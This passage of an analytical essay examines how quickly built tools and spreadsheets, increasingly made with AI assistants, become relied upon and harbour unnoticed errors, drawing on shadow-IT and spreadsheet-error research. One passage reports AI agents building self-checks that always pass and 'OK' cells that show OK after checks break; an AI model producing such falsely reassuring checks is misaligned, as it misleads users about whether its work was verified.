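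Agents' code may survive for less time in projects that review fewer changes. Xia and Miller found that for every ten percentage points more of a project's changes that went in without review, the hazard ratio of its agents' code rose by about 6%. The six project characteristics they tested, including this one, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, so it would be rash to extend the pattern to private scripts that nobody reviews. Even if it held there, it wouldn't show that such scripts drop out of use sooner, because developers in a shared project can change bad code when they come across it, whereas a bad script on someone's laptop may keep running.

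To find out how long throwaway tools last, researchers would need to follow them from the day they are made. A survey of tools in use today would greatly overrepresent the long-lived ones. In the department at the start of this section, such a survey would find that 85% of tools were long-lived, although only 5% of the tools the department makes are. A better study would randomly sample tools from an assistant's records of what it had built, with the users' permission, and log every time they were later run or opened. The methods from the code studies would then apply almost unchanged, with a tool's last use replacing a line's first edit.

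The hard part would be deciding when a tool had dropped out of use. If researchers counted a tool as abandoned after 90 idle days, they would be wrong about a script that somebody runs once a year for the annual accounts. Waiting more than a year would avoid that mistake but make the study longer.

Run logs would also overstate use when a tool starts automatically. The refund script would have run at six every Monday even if no one wanted the total anymore. Researchers would therefore have to record when the script ran, who opened the spreadsheet, and which other files used its data.

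## How people and systems come to depend on an unofficial tool

A tool can stay in use for years without mattering to anyone but its maker. Premise 3 is that others come to depend on some of the tools that last, without any recorded decision that they should. There is good evidence that people and programs come to rely on unofficial tools. It is harder to show that nobody decided they should, because a manager elsewhere in the company may have approved a tool that the IT department has never heard of.

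### How dependence builds up

Dependence usually grows through small steps that each seem sensible. The order of the steps varies, and many tools are only ever useful to one person. The refund script from the first section went through most of the steps.

Dependence starts with repeated use. The manager could have done without the figure when the analyst ran the script for a single meeting, but came to expect it after receiving it every Monday for two months. Repeated use also builds trust in a tool, even if it contains an error that hasn't shown up yet.

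Sharing a tool brings in users who don't know its limits. The analyst knew that the script just added up a column, but the colleague who copied it may have known only that it produced the refund total. Later corrections to the original also don't reach the copy.

Once a script is scheduled, nobody has to start it by hand, so the person who might have glanced at the result is no longer involved. The script also keeps running by default until someone stops it.

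Once other files read a tool's output, more files can come to depend on it without the maker's involvement. Suppose the spreadsheet of refund totals feeds two files, each of those feeds two more, and each of those feeds another two. Fourteen files depend on the script, but someone who checked only the spreadsheet's direct links would find two. Programs will also usually keep calculating with any number they receive, including an odd figure that a person might question.

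Dependence is hardest to reverse when people have reorganised their work around the tool. Suppose the retailer's website team used to send finance its own monthly refund total in US dollars, but stopped because the shared spreadsheet made this seem pointless. Finance can't return to the old method unless the website team resumes sending its total. The company has also lost an independent figure that might have exposed the currency error.

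When the maker of a tool leaves, people and systems still depend on it, but the person most likely to know the assumptions built into it is gone. If an AI assistant wrote the code, the maker may never have understood it, so the company loses less technical knowledge than it once would have. A successor can ask an assistant to explain every line, but the assistant can't tell from the code alone who uses the tool's output or what they use it for.

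AI assistants make it less serious when a tool people depend on stops working. If the refund script failed, someone who knew what it did could probably have an assistant write a replacement that morning. But if the script kept running and produced wrong totals, nobody would know to replace it.

### From personal spreadsheet to accidental app

Spreadsheet researchers described this pattern long before AI assistants could write code. Grossman (2008), in *Source Code Protection for Applications Written in Microsoft Excel and Google Spreadsheet*, sorted spreadsheets that reach other users into three classes:

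- **Intentional applications** are spreadsheets that developers deliberately build for other people. One of Grossman's examples went to thousands of users in a multinational company.
- **De facto applications** are spreadsheets that someone builds for personal use and that end up on other people's computers.
- **Accidental legacy applications** are spreadsheets that a person inherits when starting a new job. Grossman mentions one that led to a loss of several million dollars.

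If the refund script were a spreadsheet, it would have become a de facto application when the colleague copied it, and an accidental legacy application when somebody took over the analyst's job. Grossman worried especially about copying because anyone who receives an ordinary spreadsheet can change its formulas while using it. After a year, two departments may have files with the same name that calculate different things.

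*A Use Case-Engineering Resources Taxonomy for Analytical Spreadsheet Models* (Grossman and Mehrotra, 2023) separates how people use a spreadsheet from the effort that went into building it. Each has three levels, which combine to give nine types of spreadsheet.

| Effort put into building it | One-off analysis | Routine business process | Many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hobby model | Gold-plated | Planned app |
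| Medium | Analytical solution | Industrial-quality model | Incidental app |
| Low | Personal productivity | Field expedient | Accidental app |

An "accidental app" is a spreadsheet that somebody built quickly, to no particular standard, and that many people now use. Grossman and Mehrotra could think of no good reason to have one. They see more justification for the "field expedient", a rough spreadsheet that has become part of a routine process, because a business may reasonably prefer a rough tool today to no tool at all.

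They also distinguish two ways a spreadsheet can change type. A "transition" is deliberate and involves planning and extra work, so it usually moves the spreadsheet up the table, and often to the right as well. An "evolution" happens without much thought and tends to move the spreadsheet to the right along the same row. Evolution is close to drift, since the tool takes on a more demanding role without anyone doing the work that role requires.

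This classification helps describe what happens but can't show how often it does. Grossman and Mehrotra call it preliminary and know of no research on accidental apps, though they have no doubt that such apps exist. They suspect that the overwhelming majority of analytical spreadsheets are in the bottom-left cell. If so, most quick spreadsheets remain minor personal tools, and premise 3 is about a small minority. The classification also excludes spreadsheets without a mathematical model, such as a file that mainly holds data and adds up a column, although a cash forecast can depend just as heavily on such a file.

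### Infrastructure as a relationship

A spreadsheet can move from one column of that table to another without any change to its cells, because the columns describe how people use it. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) similarly argues that a thing becomes infrastructure only in relation to what people do with it. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but to a plumber it is the thing being worked on. Star and Ruhleder therefore thought it better to ask when something is infrastructure than what infrastructure is.

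"Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" lists eight properties of infrastructure. It is embedded in other arrangements, and people can use it without setting it up for each task. It reaches beyond a single event or place. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join the group, and it both shapes the group's habits and adapts to them. It connects to other tools through shared standards and builds on whatever was there before. People notice it when it breaks.

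By the ninth month, the refund script had most of these properties for the finance team. A new member would simply have learned that the refund figure comes from that cell. The analyst had seen the script as a small job for a meeting, so the analyst and the finance team could have given quite different answers about its importance and both been right.

The last property helps only when people notice the breakdown. Star and Ruhleder's examples are a server going down, a bridge washing away and a power cut, all hard to miss. But the refund script kept producing plausible totals, so the finance team never had an interruption that made it notice how much it relied on them.

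Some unofficial infrastructure is visible all along. *Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes StreetNet, a computer network in Havana maintained by thousands of volunteers. Its cables run between houses in plain view. An office script that crashes every few weeks could be just as well known to everyone who relies on it, and may be harder to forget than a reliable tool.

Star and Ruhleder's main case also shows that designers can't make people depend on a tool just by planning for it. They studied the Worm Community System, which its designers hoped would become the central source of information for about 1,400 biologists who study a tiny worm. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. The designers had consulted users carefully, and most of the biologists interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many used general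 internet tools instead. A company therefore can't tell which tools its staff depend on by looking at a list of the ones it meant them to use.

### Why staff build or adopt their own tools

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 publications and sorts the causes into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. In the refund example, the AI assistant was an enabler because it made the script possible, and the meeting was a motivator. A barrier was missing because nothing prevented a colleague from scheduling a copy on an office computer.

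Interviews suggest that AI has strengthened the enablers most. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use outside the organisation's controls. Interviewees said that AI tools were on everybody's phone and that a licence was easy to buy. They also described time pressure, databases from the 1980s, and four- or five-year planning cycles that left official purchases far behind. Some staff took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, and administrators at some operators could install software without asking anyone.

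Most of these causes are ordinary problems at work, which fits the NCSC's view that staff seldom act out of malice. Banning unofficial tools doesn't fix these problems. Several of the Australian interviewees thought strict blocking would just move the activity to personal devices, where they couldn't see it.

Shadow IT research is better at explaining how unofficial systems arise than at counting them. Of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 63 used qualitative methods, mostly case studies and interviews. The review cites a finding that 80% of employees use software that the IT organisation hasn't approved. But that figure includes programs that staff download and use alone, so it doesn't measure how many people have built something that others rely on.

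### What happens after a company discovers a shadow system

The most detailed evidence on dependence comes from *Leaving the Shadow* (2020), which profiles 27 shadow IT systems that companies had already discovered. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner conducted 35 interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, with 29 people who had built, used, paid for or overseen the systems. The systems came from 17 organisations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland, including banks, insurers and manufacturers.

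| Outcome after discovery | Systems | Usual circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Phased out with no successor | 4 | Small system, unimportant task, technical and social problems |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | Usually a small system with technical and social problems |
| Kept, with the IT department taking over | 4 | Large system, important task, strict IT policies |
| Kept, with the business unit still in charge | 8 | Important task, relaxed IT policies, few serious problems |

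Companies usually dropped a system when it had both technical and social problems. Technical problems here include outdated software and poor connections to other systems. Social problems concern the people and the task, such as reliance on one expert, a supplier that disappears, or faulty business logic. A recycling firm, for instance, had put computers in its trucks to help with routing. Their operating system soon became outdated, and the software supplier went bankrupt. The system was already in the trucks by the time the IT department got involved, but the firm gave it up without a replacement because the task wasn't important enough.

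Task relevance, meaning how critical a task is to the organisation, helps explain why that firm could stop. When the task was critical, companies replaced a bad system or kept a good one. Discovering an unofficial tool therefore doesn't end a company's dependence on the work the tool does, and a company that deletes the tool may need another the same day.

#### Scope of use

Companies discontinued only two of the eight widely used systems, compared with 13 of the 19 less widely used ones. Fürstenau and colleagues say this is partly because widely used systems are deeply embedded in routines and connected to other systems, which makes them harder to remove.

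Companies did discontinue two of the large systems. One was a file-sharing service with many users but few technical connections, so switching to a central service was feasible. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of dependence if they can all easily switch to something else. The other was a customer relationship management system, which its company could replace because employees built extra Excel sheets to supplement the new system. People and other systems could come to depend on those sheets too.

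Some of the large systems may have lasted partly because they worked well, and not only because they were embedded. Ten of the 12 systems that companies kept had neither technical nor social problems, and the other two had only technical ones. A good system tends to attract users, and it also gives its owners little reason to scrap it. Twenty-seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

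#### Loss of key people

Fürstenau and colleagues describe the danger when a system's developer retires after whole chains of work have come to depend on it. Good documentation only partly makes up for the loss. At one IT services firm, an employee had built a database for planning the firm's computer systems. Its data structure was chaotic, only that employee understood it, and its unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near misses. When the firm replaced the database, it retained the employee's knowledge by involving them in building the new one.

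Sales staff at a reinsurance company used an unofficial system to calculate damage ratios for contracts. The system relied heavily on the knowledge of external consultants. The company replaced it when it moved to a new version of Excel.

In these cases, a system's dependence on a person was a reason to get rid of it, but only after somebody had noticed the dependence. When the refund script's maker left, nobody treated the departure as a problem with the script. The study can't show how often this happens, because it couldn't include systems that nobody had discovered.

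#### Benefits, and systems that are out in the open

Researchers have also found benefits in shadow IT. According to Fürstenau and colleagues, unofficial systems can make up for weaknesses in central ones, speed up change and encourage initiative. Staff at one bank had built a system that automatically delivered outside market data to the bank's departments, which helped the bank compete. The system worked well and had many users, so when the bank discovered it during a reorganisation, it kept the system and made the IT department responsible for it. A ban on unofficial systems would have prevented staff from building this useful one too.

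A company can keep many of these benefits by telling the IT department about the system. Researchers call a system "business-managed IT" when a business unit runs it with the IT department's knowledge, sometimes with shared responsibility. The software and the people may stay the same. Klotz and colleagues point out that some ways of governing a system work only once it is disclosed, since an IT department can't agree on who will maintain a system it doesn't know exists.

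An unofficial system can become widely known without anyone reviewing it. A marketing department at another bank had an unofficial customer database connected to several other systems. When the bank discovered the database, it added it to its official list of applications, but the marketing department refused to explain its requirements to the IT department, blocked a transfer of control and continued developing the database with an outside consultant. Listing a tool is a promotion only if somebody also decides that the tool is fit for its current use. In several of the companies that Fürstenau and colleagues studied, the business unit stayed in charge because the IT department was weak, distant or overloaded.

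These 27 cases show that dependence on unofficial systems can become serious, but not how often it does. The researchers looked for cases that interviewees considered critical or revealing, and could include only systems that people were willing to discuss. For 21 of the 27, they had just one person's account. Some of the systems were more substantial than a throwaway script, and at least three involved outside consultants.

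Most of these systems had no written documentation, which the researchers attribute partly to business units deliberately hiding what they had built. That fits the second half of premise 3, although a department that hides a system from IT has often made a decision about it without recording that decision where anyone else could examine it.

### Apps that staff build with AI

The companies in that study often needed a consultant or a skilled employee to build a system, but by late 2025 far more people could build one. Retool, which sells a platform for building internal business software, surveyed 817 "builders", including its own customers. In *The build vs. buy shift*, McKeon (2026) reports that 60% had built something outside the IT department's oversight in the past year, and 25% said they did so frequently. When asked why, 31% of this group said they could build faster than IT, and 25%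 said existing software didn't meet their needs.

Some of what they built exists to supply other systems. About half of the group had made dashboards, automated workflows or internal tools, but 39% had built connections that let programs exchange data, and 32% had built pipelines that move data from one place to another. Other programs depend on these connections and pipelines almost from the start. They may never have a period like the refund script's early months, when only a manager was waiting for its total.

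In the full sample, 51% had used AI to build production software that their teams were using at the time. McKeon doesn't report how many of these tools were also outside IT oversight, so the two percentages can't be combined to show how often teams relied on unofficial tools. Tools outside IT oversight may still have had a manager's approval, since nearly two-thirds of respondents were senior managers or above, and some of them presumably had the authority to approve a tool for their own teams.

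The sample is also a poor guide to office workers in general. Over a third of respondents were software engineers or developers, and people who build tools are the most likely to answer a survey about building them. Retool also benefits if companies conclude that they need a controlled place for staff to build apps. The same commercial interest applies to its *AI governance report 2026*, in which a technology chief describes staff putting real company data into vibe-coding tools with little security.

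Appian, another company that sells software for building business apps, surveyed AI decision-makers and IT leaders in Britain. Its *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) uses the word "aloneware" to warn about AI-built apps that are isolated from one another. According to Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026), 79% of respondents spent at least 10% of their innovation budgets on developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing isolated apps. Shepherd's *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (2026) reports that more than half expected AI-built apps to take at least 20% of those budgets within two years.

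These figures suggest that companies are paying to maintain such apps, which they probably wouldn't do if nobody used them. But the 79% combines the costs of building new apps and maintaining old ones, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money reflects dependence. Appian also has a reason to make independent AI development look expensive. Gartner's *Appian Turns to Modernization as AI-Native Tools Threaten the Low-Code Market* (2026) describes growing pressure on companies like Appian from vibe-coding platforms and coding agents.

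A case from Romania shows how quickly people can now make a tool and share it with others. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) describe an app for managing school trips. One of them, a primary-school teacher with no programming background, wrote most of the specification in Romanian. The other, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. Google's tool built the app in about seven minutes, and publishing it online took about three more. The computer scientist needed about four hours to build a comparable app by hand.

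The pair then spent more than 24 hours testing it. They found it accepted two identical trips on the same day and let them move a class trip to the year 1 AD. Few people would spend 200 times as long testing a tool as an assistant spent building it, and most teachers don't have a computer scientist to help.

The app's makers intended it from the start to solve a problem for the teacher and colleagues, so it isn't a clear example of an accidental application. The case study ends with testing, so it doesn't show that any school came to rely on the app, but it does show how one could. The app records which pupils have paid for a trip, and once teachers stopped keeping that list on paper, they would need the app to know whom to ask for money. They would also depend on Google, since the makers couldn't download the app and run it themselves.

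### Evidence that most unofficial AI use stays separate

The Australian interviews are the best evidence against assuming that unofficial AI tools are spreading through companies' systems. All but one of the 27 organisations had seen shadow AI, and some interviewees estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that people mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise documents and to look things up. Some used AI to write code, usually for occasional or exploratory work that wasn't critical to operations. Nobody reported unofficial AI agents, and the researchers found no sign that staff had built AI into safety-critical systems.

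People and systems depend on a scheduled script in a way that they don't depend on a summary that somebody reads and edits once. If most unofficial AI use is like the summary, shadow AI can be common even when very few tools are critical. Surveys that count everyone who uses an unapproved chatbot are therefore weak evidence for or against premise 3.

These operators face strict regulation and tightly control their most sensitive systems, so the result might be quite different at a retailer or a marketing agency. It may also leave out tools that frontline staff have made, because the interviewees were mostly senior leaders, who may not know about them. A leader is likely to hear about a popular chatbot but not about a script that someone wrote with its help and left running on an office computer. The script doesn't need AI to run once it is written, so a company that monitors its staff's use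 of AI services may never see it again.

Premise 3 requires only that some tools gain dependants without a recorded decision, and the spreadsheet and shadow IT cases make that hard to doubt. They can't confirm the first section's made-up figure of one in ten surviving tools becoming critical. The Australian interviews suggest a lower share where companies control their systems closely, while the Retool survey suggests it could be higher among people who regularly build tools at work.

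A few of the Australian organisations did have home-made AI systems, which staff had built to answer questions from a chosen set of documents. One interviewee said the organisation didn't know about these until their makers wanted "to start sharing" them. A request to share gives the organisation a chance to decide whether others should rely on the tool. Nobody made such a request for the refund script, because the colleague only had to copy a file.

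## What spreadsheet research shows about hidden errors

Premise 4 is that many of these artifacts contain errors that do not show up in use. Spreadsheets provide the longest record for testing this, because office workers have built them without review since the 1980s and researchers have counted the mistakes for almost as long. Researchers broadly agree that mistakes are common and hard to find, but disagree about how many affect anything important.

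### Error rates in the laboratory

In a typical laboratory study, participants read a short business problem with a known answer and build a spreadsheet to solve it. In the popular Wall task, they calculate the price of building a wall in either of two materials. The researchers then measure the **cell error rate**, the share of cells that contain an original mistake. A cell that is wrong only because it uses a number from a faulty cell doesn't count.

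In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) averaged 14 spreadsheet studies in which 967 people worked alone, and found errors in 3.9% of cells. Programmers do only slightly better, with errors in an average of 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of industry code inspections. Panko's explanation is that, in any field, people get 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial mental steps wrong. If so, a short script written by hand should contain mistakes at a similar rate.

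Experience seems to help only a little. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) reports that 35% of undergraduates produced a faulty spreadsheet on the Wall task, as did 35% of business students with little experience and 24% of those with a lot. The experienced group had only 17 people, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Many of the mistakes on this task were omissions. The instructions say that crews of two will work three eight-hour days, and people often left out the number of workers, days or hours. Panko warns that omissions are especially hard to catch later. To find one, a reviewer has to think of a formula that isn't in the spreadsheet.

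The risk of error also varies from one step to another, which an average doesn't show. In *Kale* (2026), a study of a spreadsheet system designed to prevent certain mistakes, some participants used ordinary Google Sheets for tasks that invited five kinds of error. Error rates ranged from 30% to 83% for four of the five, and nobody made the fifth. These rates come from steps chosen because they are risky, while the 3.9% average also covers cells that almost anyone would get right.

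### How small error rates add up

An error rate of a few per cent sounds tolerable until a result depends on many cells. Suppose each cell has a chance e of containing a mistake, and that a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Each cell is then right with probability 1 − e, and n cells are all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore

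1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each cell has a 1% chance of containing an error, a spreadsheet with 100 cells has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The table gives other cases, and its lowest error rate, 0.4%, comes from an audit of British tax spreadsheets.

| Cells the result depends on | e = 0.4% | e = 1% | e = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 25 | 10% | 22% | 63% |
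| 100 | 33% | 63% | 98% |

The formula overstates the chance of a mistake when people copy cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, found that each mistake appeared in ten cells on average, usually because somebody had copied a formula along a row or column. If 100 cells contain only ten different formulas, each filling ten cells, n is closer to 10 than to 100, and at a 1% error rate the chance of a mistake falls from 63% to about 10%.

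Short tools are also much safer than long ones. At the 3.9% rate, a script with five steps would have about an 18% chance of containing a mistake, close to the 20% in the earlier invented review calculation. The formula also counts every mistake equally, including those with no important effect.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

Figures vary much more in audits of spreadsheets that organisations actually use. The last two rows of the table come from researchers at Dartmouth's business school, who first audited 50 spreadsheets without access to the people who built them. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) describes their audit of 25 more, in which they discussed each suspected error with the person who had built the spreadsheet.

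| Field evidence | Spreadsheets | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Panko's 2000 review, all audits | 367 | 24% |
| Panko's 2000 review, audits from 1997 on | 54 | 91% |
| Panko's 2016 review, intensive inspections | 85 | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues, without the builders | 50 | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues, with the builders | 25 | 64% |

The 24% is low mainly because 273 of the 367 spreadsheets came from a British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to raise the tax bill. The higher figures also have problems. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined an earlier version of Panko's average, which put the share of faulty spreadsheets at 94% and the cell error rate at 5.2%. Most of the underlying sources gave little or no detail on what they counted as an error or how they had looked for errors. One source supplied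 70% of the spreadsheets behind the 5.2%. It reported the share of formulas that raised "issues" when an auditor first saw them, and the builders then revised those models six times on average. Powell and colleagues think nobody can give managers a reliable figure, though they don't think errors are rare.

The measured error rate in spreadsheets depends heavily on what counts as an error. Audits of 50 spreadsheets found errors in 1.79% of formula cells, but 38% of the separate mistakes were numbers typed directly into formulas, which can give the right answer for years. The same researchers later put the rate at between 0.8% and 1.8%, depending on the definition.

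The auditors may also have missed some errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and had nobody to explain it to them. Of the 381 points they raised about the 25 spreadsheets, interviews with the builders then confirmed only 117 as errors, and nine spreadsheets had none. These spreadsheets may be better than average, because the builders were volunteers who supplied ones they understood well.

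Most throwaway tools are probably much smaller than the spreadsheets in these audits. Half of the 50 spreadsheets had at least 1,294 formulas. The compounding formula implies that a smaller share of small tools contain errors, so it would be wrong to say that 94% of quick scripts are faulty.

### Whether anyone notices

People who build spreadsheets tend to underestimate the chance that they have made an error. Panko describes an experiment in which students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated that chance. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made an error. Later, in class, well over half raised their hands when asked whether they thought they were among the 14% without errors.

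Having a second person check a spreadsheet helps less than many people would expect. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko found that people detected an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. The earlier calculation assumed the same rate for the invented colleague, which is reasonable for an ordinary mistake. But detection rates varied widely between errors. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, each of the three hardest errors was found by fewer than 10% of participants, and more than 40% missed even the easiest error.

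Groups find more spreadsheet errors than individuals and produce fewer faulty spreadsheets. In one experiment described in the review by Powell and colleagues, individuals found about a third of the errors and groups found about two-thirds. Panko found that group members mostly pooled the errors they had already found alone. Pooling could explain most of the gain, since three people who each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding an error would together find about 70% of the errors. In another experiment, 86% of students who built a spreadsheet alone produced a faulty one, compared with 27% of groups of three.

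None of this shows whether errors come to light when people use a tool, which is what premise 4 is about. The most direct evidence is a two-part experiment by Teo and Tan, described in the same review. Participants built a spreadsheet from a written problem, then changed some of its assumptions to see what would happen. In the second part, they corrected 39% of their mechanical errors, such as typing slips, and 30% of their logic errors and omissions. Most of the original errors therefore survived the first round of use, and the changes introduced new ones. A classroom exercise can't show how many would survive a year of real work, where a wrong number might lead to a complaint.

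Long use can also make people more confident in a tool than they should be. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts. Several analysts were certain that their spreadsheets contained no errors because they had used them successfully so many times. The refund script had a similar record after fifty Mondays. Of those interviewed, 49% had encountered errors carried over from reused spreadsheets. One large nonprofit had calculated returns on investment with a faulty worksheet for several years, and the error affected contracts worth about $10 million.

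### How many errors matter

Many spreadsheet errors are harmless, but some are large. When Powell and colleagues corrected the 117 confirmed errors, 47 of the corrections changed no result. The researchers could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the others, and it was below 10% for 47 of those and above 100% for four. The largest error in money terms was over $100 million. According to their builders, few of the spreadsheets contained errors serious enough to make them useless.

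But an error with no effect today may have one later. Many of the 47 were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell when the right and wrong cells happened to hold the same number. Such a formula gives the right result until one of the two numbers changes. This is a latent error, like the refund script's currency assumption. An audit on a single day is therefore better evidence of current harm than of what happens when a tool's surroundings change.

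Caulkins and colleagues studied how spreadsheet errors affect decisions. Of the 44 respondents whose answers they could classify, 25 thought errors were a significant threat to decisions, ten used spreadsheets to inform decisions but weren't particularly worried, and nine didn't use them very directly for decisions. Most could describe an error that had led to a loss or a bad decision. But many organisations had faulty spreadsheets and reported no serious harm.

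The unworried respondents argued, reasonably, that a spreadsheet is usually only one input to a decision, and that an experienced manager weighs its number against everything else they know. Of the 45 people in the sample, 43 checked whether the bottom line looked plausible, but some admitted that this check has limits. A mistake worth several million dollars passed many such checks before an analyst found it by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a board presentation. The inflated refund total would probably have passed them too.

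This protection also depends on a person seeing the number before anyone acts on it. Caulkins and colleagues note that in some cases, such as automatic billing, the spreadsheet effectively made the decision. The cash forecast lacked this protection because it read the refund total directly.

Important spreadsheets are not necessarily better made. One of the best that Powell and colleagues saw was for scheduling nurses and doctors, where a mistake would have done little harm. Some of the spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate billions in tax liabilities were error-prone and very hard to understand. At least eight of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed described important spreadsheets that got less review than usual because they were confidential, urgent or the work of an independent-minded executive.

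#### Whether spreadsheet users survive

One can also question the danger by checking whether companies that use spreadsheets heavily are more likely to fail. *Spreadsheets and Long Term Corporate Survival* (Croll, 2012) compared groups of large British companies over about 16 years. About 54% of a control group were still active in 2012, compared with 71% of companies that had bought an Excel add-in for simulating risks, attended a seminar on risk analysis, or both.

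This comparison provides very little evidence about errors, because the groups differed in other ways. Croll had owned the business that sold the software and seminars, and the sample came from its sales records. The control group was large companies that weren't in those records, and nearly all of them presumably used spreadsheets too. Companies that pay for risk software may be richer or more careful than others, which could help them survive whatever errors their spreadsheets contain. Croll did not adjust for size, profitability or industry.

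Among companies that bought other products, 62% survived, a rate not far above the control group's. In a small pilot study, companies that sent people to the seminar survived less often than other customers (29 of 40 against 32 of 38), though the difference was not statistically significant. Survival is also a very coarse measure of harm. The retailer in the refund example could postpone hiring because of a bad forecast and still be in business 16 years later.

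### JPMorgan and England's missing Covid cases

People often cite two public failures as proof that a spreadsheet can do enormous damage. Both support that claim, but neither is a clear case of a throwaway spreadsheet that gradually became important.

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. The bank judged their risk using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) reports that the bank's model divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average, which halves the result. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change of 2 is 40% of the average, 5, but only 20% of the sum, 10. The error therefore made the trades look safer than they were. However, the bank lost the money on the trades themselves, and a correct figure might not have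 stopped them.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, as Thorne and Collins summarise it, found that staff had to copy and paste data by hand, that the model had too few resources, and that the bank had approved it under pressure. Somebody decided that the model was fit for an important job, so this was a promotion, although evidently a poor one. The spreadsheets were critical from the moment the bank relied on them to measure the risk of such a large portfolio, so the case is an example of failed review rather than of stakes rising unnoticed.

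In autumn 2020, Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests out of its daily figures because it used an old Excel file format to move laboratory results into its national system. The format holds at most 65,536 rows, and results beyond that limit were lost. The people tested still received their results, but contact tracers learned of the cases late.

This is closer to the refund script. The row limit did no harm until the number of results outgrew it, and whoever chose the format may have meant it as a stopgap. The number of people at risk rose with the epidemic, but the file's job was clearly critical from the start, because national case counts and contact tracing depended on it.

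Thorne and Collins's collection of 121 public spreadsheet failures includes a less serious case that fits the pattern better. Experienced staff at an Australian racecourse knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions for the Hobart Cup needed an informal correction. After they left, the spreadsheet stayed in use without it, and in 2026 the horses ran about 37 metres less than the advertised 2,400. Thorne and Collins conclude from all 121 cases that the harm depends mainly on how critical the spreadsheet is, and rarely on the size of the error. Their cases can't show how often errors do harm, because mistakes that people fix quietly rarely make the news.

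### Spreadsheets that AI builds

The human error rates don't transfer directly to AI, because AI models make different mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave the Wall task to about 20 models available in early 2025, and 16 of them calculated both prices correctly. The models did at least as well as the students in the earlier experiments, but papers on this task date back to the 1990s, so some models may have seen it in training. The same models varied widely as reviewers. In a simple spreadsheet with 12 planted errors, one model found all 12 and another found two. None noticed two subtle errors in a harder set of formulas.

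Those models are now old. In a more current test, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked 20 agents to build financial spreadsheets from scratch for 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The best agents got nearly all the easy tasks numerically right, but the best result was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest. Only 16% of the top agent's spreadsheets were both correct and up to professional standards of layout, labelling and ease of checking.

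The 59% and Panko's 3.9% can't be compared directly, because an agent could fail many of these tasks while making fewer mistakes per step than a person. A task counted as right only if every answer was right, and one task had 130 answers. By the compounding formula, an agent that made a mistake in 0.5% of steps would complete about 61% of 100-step tasks without error. This is only an illustration, since Poeltl and colleagues didn't measure errors per step or test human modellers for comparison.

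Of the spreadsheets with wrong answers made by agents running Claude and GPT models, 85% were wrong because the agent had misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement. One agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. The refund script made a similar mistake when it added Canadian dollars to US dollars. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic can miss such mistakes because the formulas may be correct.

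Agents also build checks that can give false reassurance. One agent set a forecast equal to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, a test that any average passes. In dozens of spreadsheets, the main warning cell could display "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had stopped working. Someone who can't read formulas might reasonably take that "OK" as evidence that the spreadsheet had been reviewed.

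AI cannot yet reliably replace a human reviewer on complicated spreadsheets. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of business tasks that include finding and correcting errors, the three best commercial models scored between 24% and 35%. Those scores date from June 2026 and also cover other kinds of work, so newer models may do better at error checking specifically.

Thorne and Collins suggest that AI may make fewer typing slips but repeat a wrong formula wherever it uses it. If so, the compounding formula, which assumes that mistakes are independent, fits AI-built spreadsheets even less well. The human detection rates are a better guide, at least when the reviewer is a person, but most of them come from participants who knew something about spreadsheets. An office worker who has never written a formula may catch fewer errors.

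Premise 4 is well supported for large spreadsheets, whether people or AI agents build them. It is less well supported for the small tools that people are most likely to leave unreviewed. A current assistant, like many people, would probably write a five-step script correctly for the data it was shown. The refund script would have produced no wrong results in a laboratory study on its first day. Error rates measured when a tool is new are a poor guide to how often its assumptions later stop being true.

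## Defects and technical debt in AI-written code

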